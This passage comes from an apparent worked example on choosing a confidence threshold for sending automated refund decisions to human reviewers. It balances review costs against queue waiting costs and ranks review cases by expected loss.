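| 340 | 30 | 23 minutes | 10,171 |
| 350 | 29 | 47 minutes | 10,933 |
| 355 | 28.5 | 95 minutes | 12,611 |

The minimum is at 320 reviews, which keeps the team busy 89% of the time. At that point, one more stop would add about 10.7 in waiting costs across the whole queue. Adding this charge to the price of a review gives the new threshold:

τ = 1 − (10 + 10.7)/200 ≈ 0.897.

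Outputs with a 0.90 probability of being correct now pass, although Chow's rule would have sent them to a reviewer. Hiring a fourth reviewer would raise the best number of reviews to about 432 and save the company roughly 1,070 a day, lowering the total cost to about 8,870. That total includes the cost of the extra reviews.

If the refunds differ in size, reviewers should take the cases with the highest expected loss first, even when others have lower confidence scores. If a wrong refund loses the full amount, a refund of 1,000 with a 0.97 probability of being correct has an expected loss of 30. A refund of 40 with a probability of 0.50 has an expected loss of 20, so reviewers should take the larger refund first.
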